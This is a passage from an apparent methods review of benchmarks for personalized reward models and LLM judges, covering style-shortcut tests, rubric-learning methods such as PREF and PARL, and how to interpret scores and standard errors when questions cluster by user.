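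The researchers first measured word overlap. The two responses in a pair scored 0.39 to 0.41 against each other on ROUGE-1, depending on the subject area, and 0.24 to 0.26 on ROUGE-L. The right responses shared more words with the list of needs, scoring 0.30 to 0.34 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.18 to 0.21 for the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the responses in a pair are close in style and differ in whether they meet the needs. The conclusion about needs is reasonable, but word overlap is weak evidence of similar style, because two answers to the same question will share many words even if one is consistently longer or more direct.

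They then trained two logistic regressions to tell right responses from wrong ones by style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, and the other used five measures: number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. They trained each on 80% of the users and tested it on the rest.

| Features | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
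|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style measures | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

For the last test, Qwen2.5-32B rewrote every response, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and syntax. The average overlap within pairs fell from 0.404 to 0.344 on ROUGE-1 and from 0.252 to 0.203 on ROUGE-L. The accuracy of six reward models changed by −2.1 to +0.8 points, within the margin of error of about three points. This is the best evidence against a shortcut based on exact wording.

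The paraphrasing test is less conclusive than it looks, because a paraphrase can preserve length, the number of points and how directly the response addresses the user. Some of the starting accuracies also differ from the main results. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model starts at 62.0% here but averages about 68.5% in the main test, a larger gap than any change caused by paraphrasing.

Style carries some information about which response is right, though the researchers treat classifier accuracies of 65% or less as a sign that it can't reliably identify the right one. Guessing would give 50%, and with roughly 150 to 215 pairs in each test set, all six accuracies are more than three standard errors above that.

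Style may predict the right response better than the table suggests, because reward models choose between two responses. If the classifiers labelled responses one at a time, their task was harder than picking the better-scoring response in a pair. Assuming that style scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong responses, and that the two scores in a pair are independent, accuracies of 61% to 65% on single responses correspond to about 66% to 71% on pairs. Many of the reward models in the benchmark score in that range.

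A classifier that scores above 50% doesn't prove that the reward models use style. It also doesn't show whether the style difference is a legitimate part of the better answer, since a response that meets more of the user's needs may have to be longer. Running the classifiers again on the paraphrased responses would show whether the traces survived. A better test would use only the pairs in which style points to the wrong response, because a reward model would need some other source of information to do well on them.

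The right responses are also better in general than the wrong ones. Human annotators rated the right responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the wrong ones 4.30 to 4.55, with smaller gaps in factual accuracy. The researchers fairly describe both kinds as high quality, but a reward model that simply scores the more helpful response higher still has an advantage.

### Rubrics as a reply to the judge problem

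*Personalized RewardBench* also shows that judging responses is fairly easy once the user's needs are known, but working out those needs is difficult. Given the correct list of needs, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response 97.8% to 99.1% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% without the list or the user's history. It had written the right responses from those lists, which probably made them easy to match. Giving general reward models the raw history instead made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a predicted list of needs, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history.

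*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) builds such a list of criteria without a reference answer. A language model first writes general criteria for the question, such as accuracy and completeness. It then reorders them to suit the user, adds any that are missing, and scores each answer against the revised list. If a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish, the general criteria might cover authenticity and flavour, and the second step would add that the dish should contain no fish. Because the steps are separate, people can inspect the criteria and reuse the general ones for other users.

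Fu and colleagues tested the method on 200 multiple-choice questions from PrefEval. It ranked the right answer first 92% of the time with both Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku, 97% with Llama 3 70B and 98% with GPT-4.1 mini. The original PrefEval paper reported that models given a one-sentence reminder were right 84% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 88% for Claude 3 Haiku and 91% for Llama 3 70B. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different studies, and models in the PrefEval paper chose an answer instead of scoring all four.

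The evidence that the personal criteria cause the improvement is mixed. When Fu and colleagues removed these criteria, accuracy fell for three of the models but barely changed for Llama 3 70B, which still chose the answer matching the user's tastes 97% of the time. General criteria alone should not produce such a high score. Either the scoring step still had the user's preference, which the full method supplies to it separately, or the model could identify the correct option without knowing the preference.

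Fu and colleagues' method starts from a short statement of the user's preference, so it helps a judge apply a preference that somebody else has already worked out. They acknowledge that real signals are noisy, implicit and change over time, and that the scorer is a language model that may be biased.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, try to learn the criteria from the raw history. (This is Yilun Qiu, not the Qiu of the flight-booking task.) Their system, PARL, writes yes-or-no criteria from up to ten of a user's past texts. It keeps only the criteria that consistently hold across those texts, so a single enthusiastic review doesn't produce a criterion that requires enthusiasm.

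Training then rewards criteria that favour the user's real text over imitations by five other systems. A central part of the reward is

Γ = Π σ(20 × (S_user − S_imitation))

where S is how well a text meets the criteria, from 0 to 1, σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and Π multiplies the results for the five imitations. If the user's text scores 0.9 and every imitation 0.8, each factor is 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If they all score the same, the product is only 0.03. Criteria that any competent text would satisfy therefore earn very little.

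The table gives the share of texts that met every criterion for the user, under the version of PARL that also rewards the user's text for meeting the criteria.

| Task | User's real text | Best imitation | Text written with no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The real text scored highest under PARL's criteria in all three tasks, though only narrowly. An ordinary LLM judge with the same history did worse, rating some generic Reddit posts above the user's own and showing no clear pattern on headlines. When PARL wrote criteria for the Amazon reviews without any history, the best imitation's pass rate was 1.8 points higher than the real review's. With ten past texts, the real review led by 2.6 points.

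But the other results suggest that many of the criteria identify human writing in general. With the user's past reviews in its prompt, a model without fine-tuning passed 32.5% of the time on Amazon reviews. Fine-tuning on many people's reviews raised that to 87.7%. The fine-tuned model may have learned to use the history better, but it may also have learned to write like a customer instead of a chatbot.

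All the competing texts in these tests came from models, so a criterion that detects chatbot prose would work well. Testing the criteria on a real review by someone else, as Sawant does with blog posts, would show whether they describe this user in particular, though they would still describe only how the user writes.

### What a score of 60% means

Suppose a model answers 400 four-option questions. It gets 60% right with the user's history, 48% with another user's history and 40% with none. Guessing would give 25%.

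| Difference | Points | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No history minus chance | 15 | Clues in the options, population priors, replies that suit most people |
| Another user's history minus none | 8 | Learning the format, information true of users in general |
| Right history minus another user's | 12 | Evidence about this user, but also shared topics, style and group traits |

The model beats chance by 35 points, but only 12 of those depend on having the right person's history, and some of those 12 may not come from inferring preferences. If the model scores 55% with the history of someone who has the same job and interests, only five points depend on what distinguishes this user from similar people.

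A developer deciding whether to add a memory feature would care more about the 20 points between the right history and none, since a real assistant seldom has another user's history. A researcher studying inference needs the 12 points between the right history and another user's, but also needs to check that the other user's history didn't lower the score. If it had lowered the score to 30%, the gap between the two histories would be 30 points, and a third of that would come from the harm done by the wrong history. On LaMP-QA, nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gap came from such harm.

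The highest achievable score matters too. If a model scores 40% with no information, 60% with the right history, and 90% when given the true preference, the history provides 20 of the 50 points that knowing the preference would add. CUPID, APM and *Personalized RewardBench* all include a condition of this kind.

The usual standard error for a score of 60% on 400 questions is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 points. That formula assumes the questions are independent. If they come from 20 users with 20 questions each, they probably aren't, because a model that misreads a user once is likely to do so again. In the extreme case, the model gets every question right for 12 users and every question wrong for the other eight. The score is still 60%, but the test has produced only 20 independent results, so the standard error is 11 points.

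Real cases fall in between. With equal numbers of questions per user, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (questions per user − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results on two questions about the same user. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.2 and the standard error is 5.4 points. The 400 questions are then worth about 83 independent ones, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 71%.

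The uncertainty in the 12-point gain needs a separate calculation. Both conditions use the same questions, so differences in difficulty between users partly cancel out, and the uncertainty depends on how much the gain varies from user to user. If the gain has a standard deviation of 20 points across the 20 users, its standard error is 20/√20, or 4.5 points, and the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval includes zero.

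PersonalBench estimates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling the bloggers and then the posts within each blogger. For posts written with no history, the LLM judge gave a same-author verdict 22% of the time, plus or minus seven points. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, treating the 250 posts as independent would give a margin of about five points.

When differences between people account for most of the variation in scores, asking more questions about the same people adds little. *Personalized RewardBench* avoids this problem by using one question per user, but it therefore cannot show whether a model does consistently well for some people and badly for others.

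The mix of users can also change the result. In *UXBench Pro*, an evaluator with knowledge of the user chose the personalized response in 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users and 38.1% for light responders. The overall figure was 45.2%, because silent and light responders made up about two-thirds of the population. Giving each group equal weight raised it to 49.9%. A sample of 20 people could easily include too many users of one type. iPrefBench's 130 tasks all concern a single persona, so adding more tasks about that persona wouldn't show how its agents would do with a different one.
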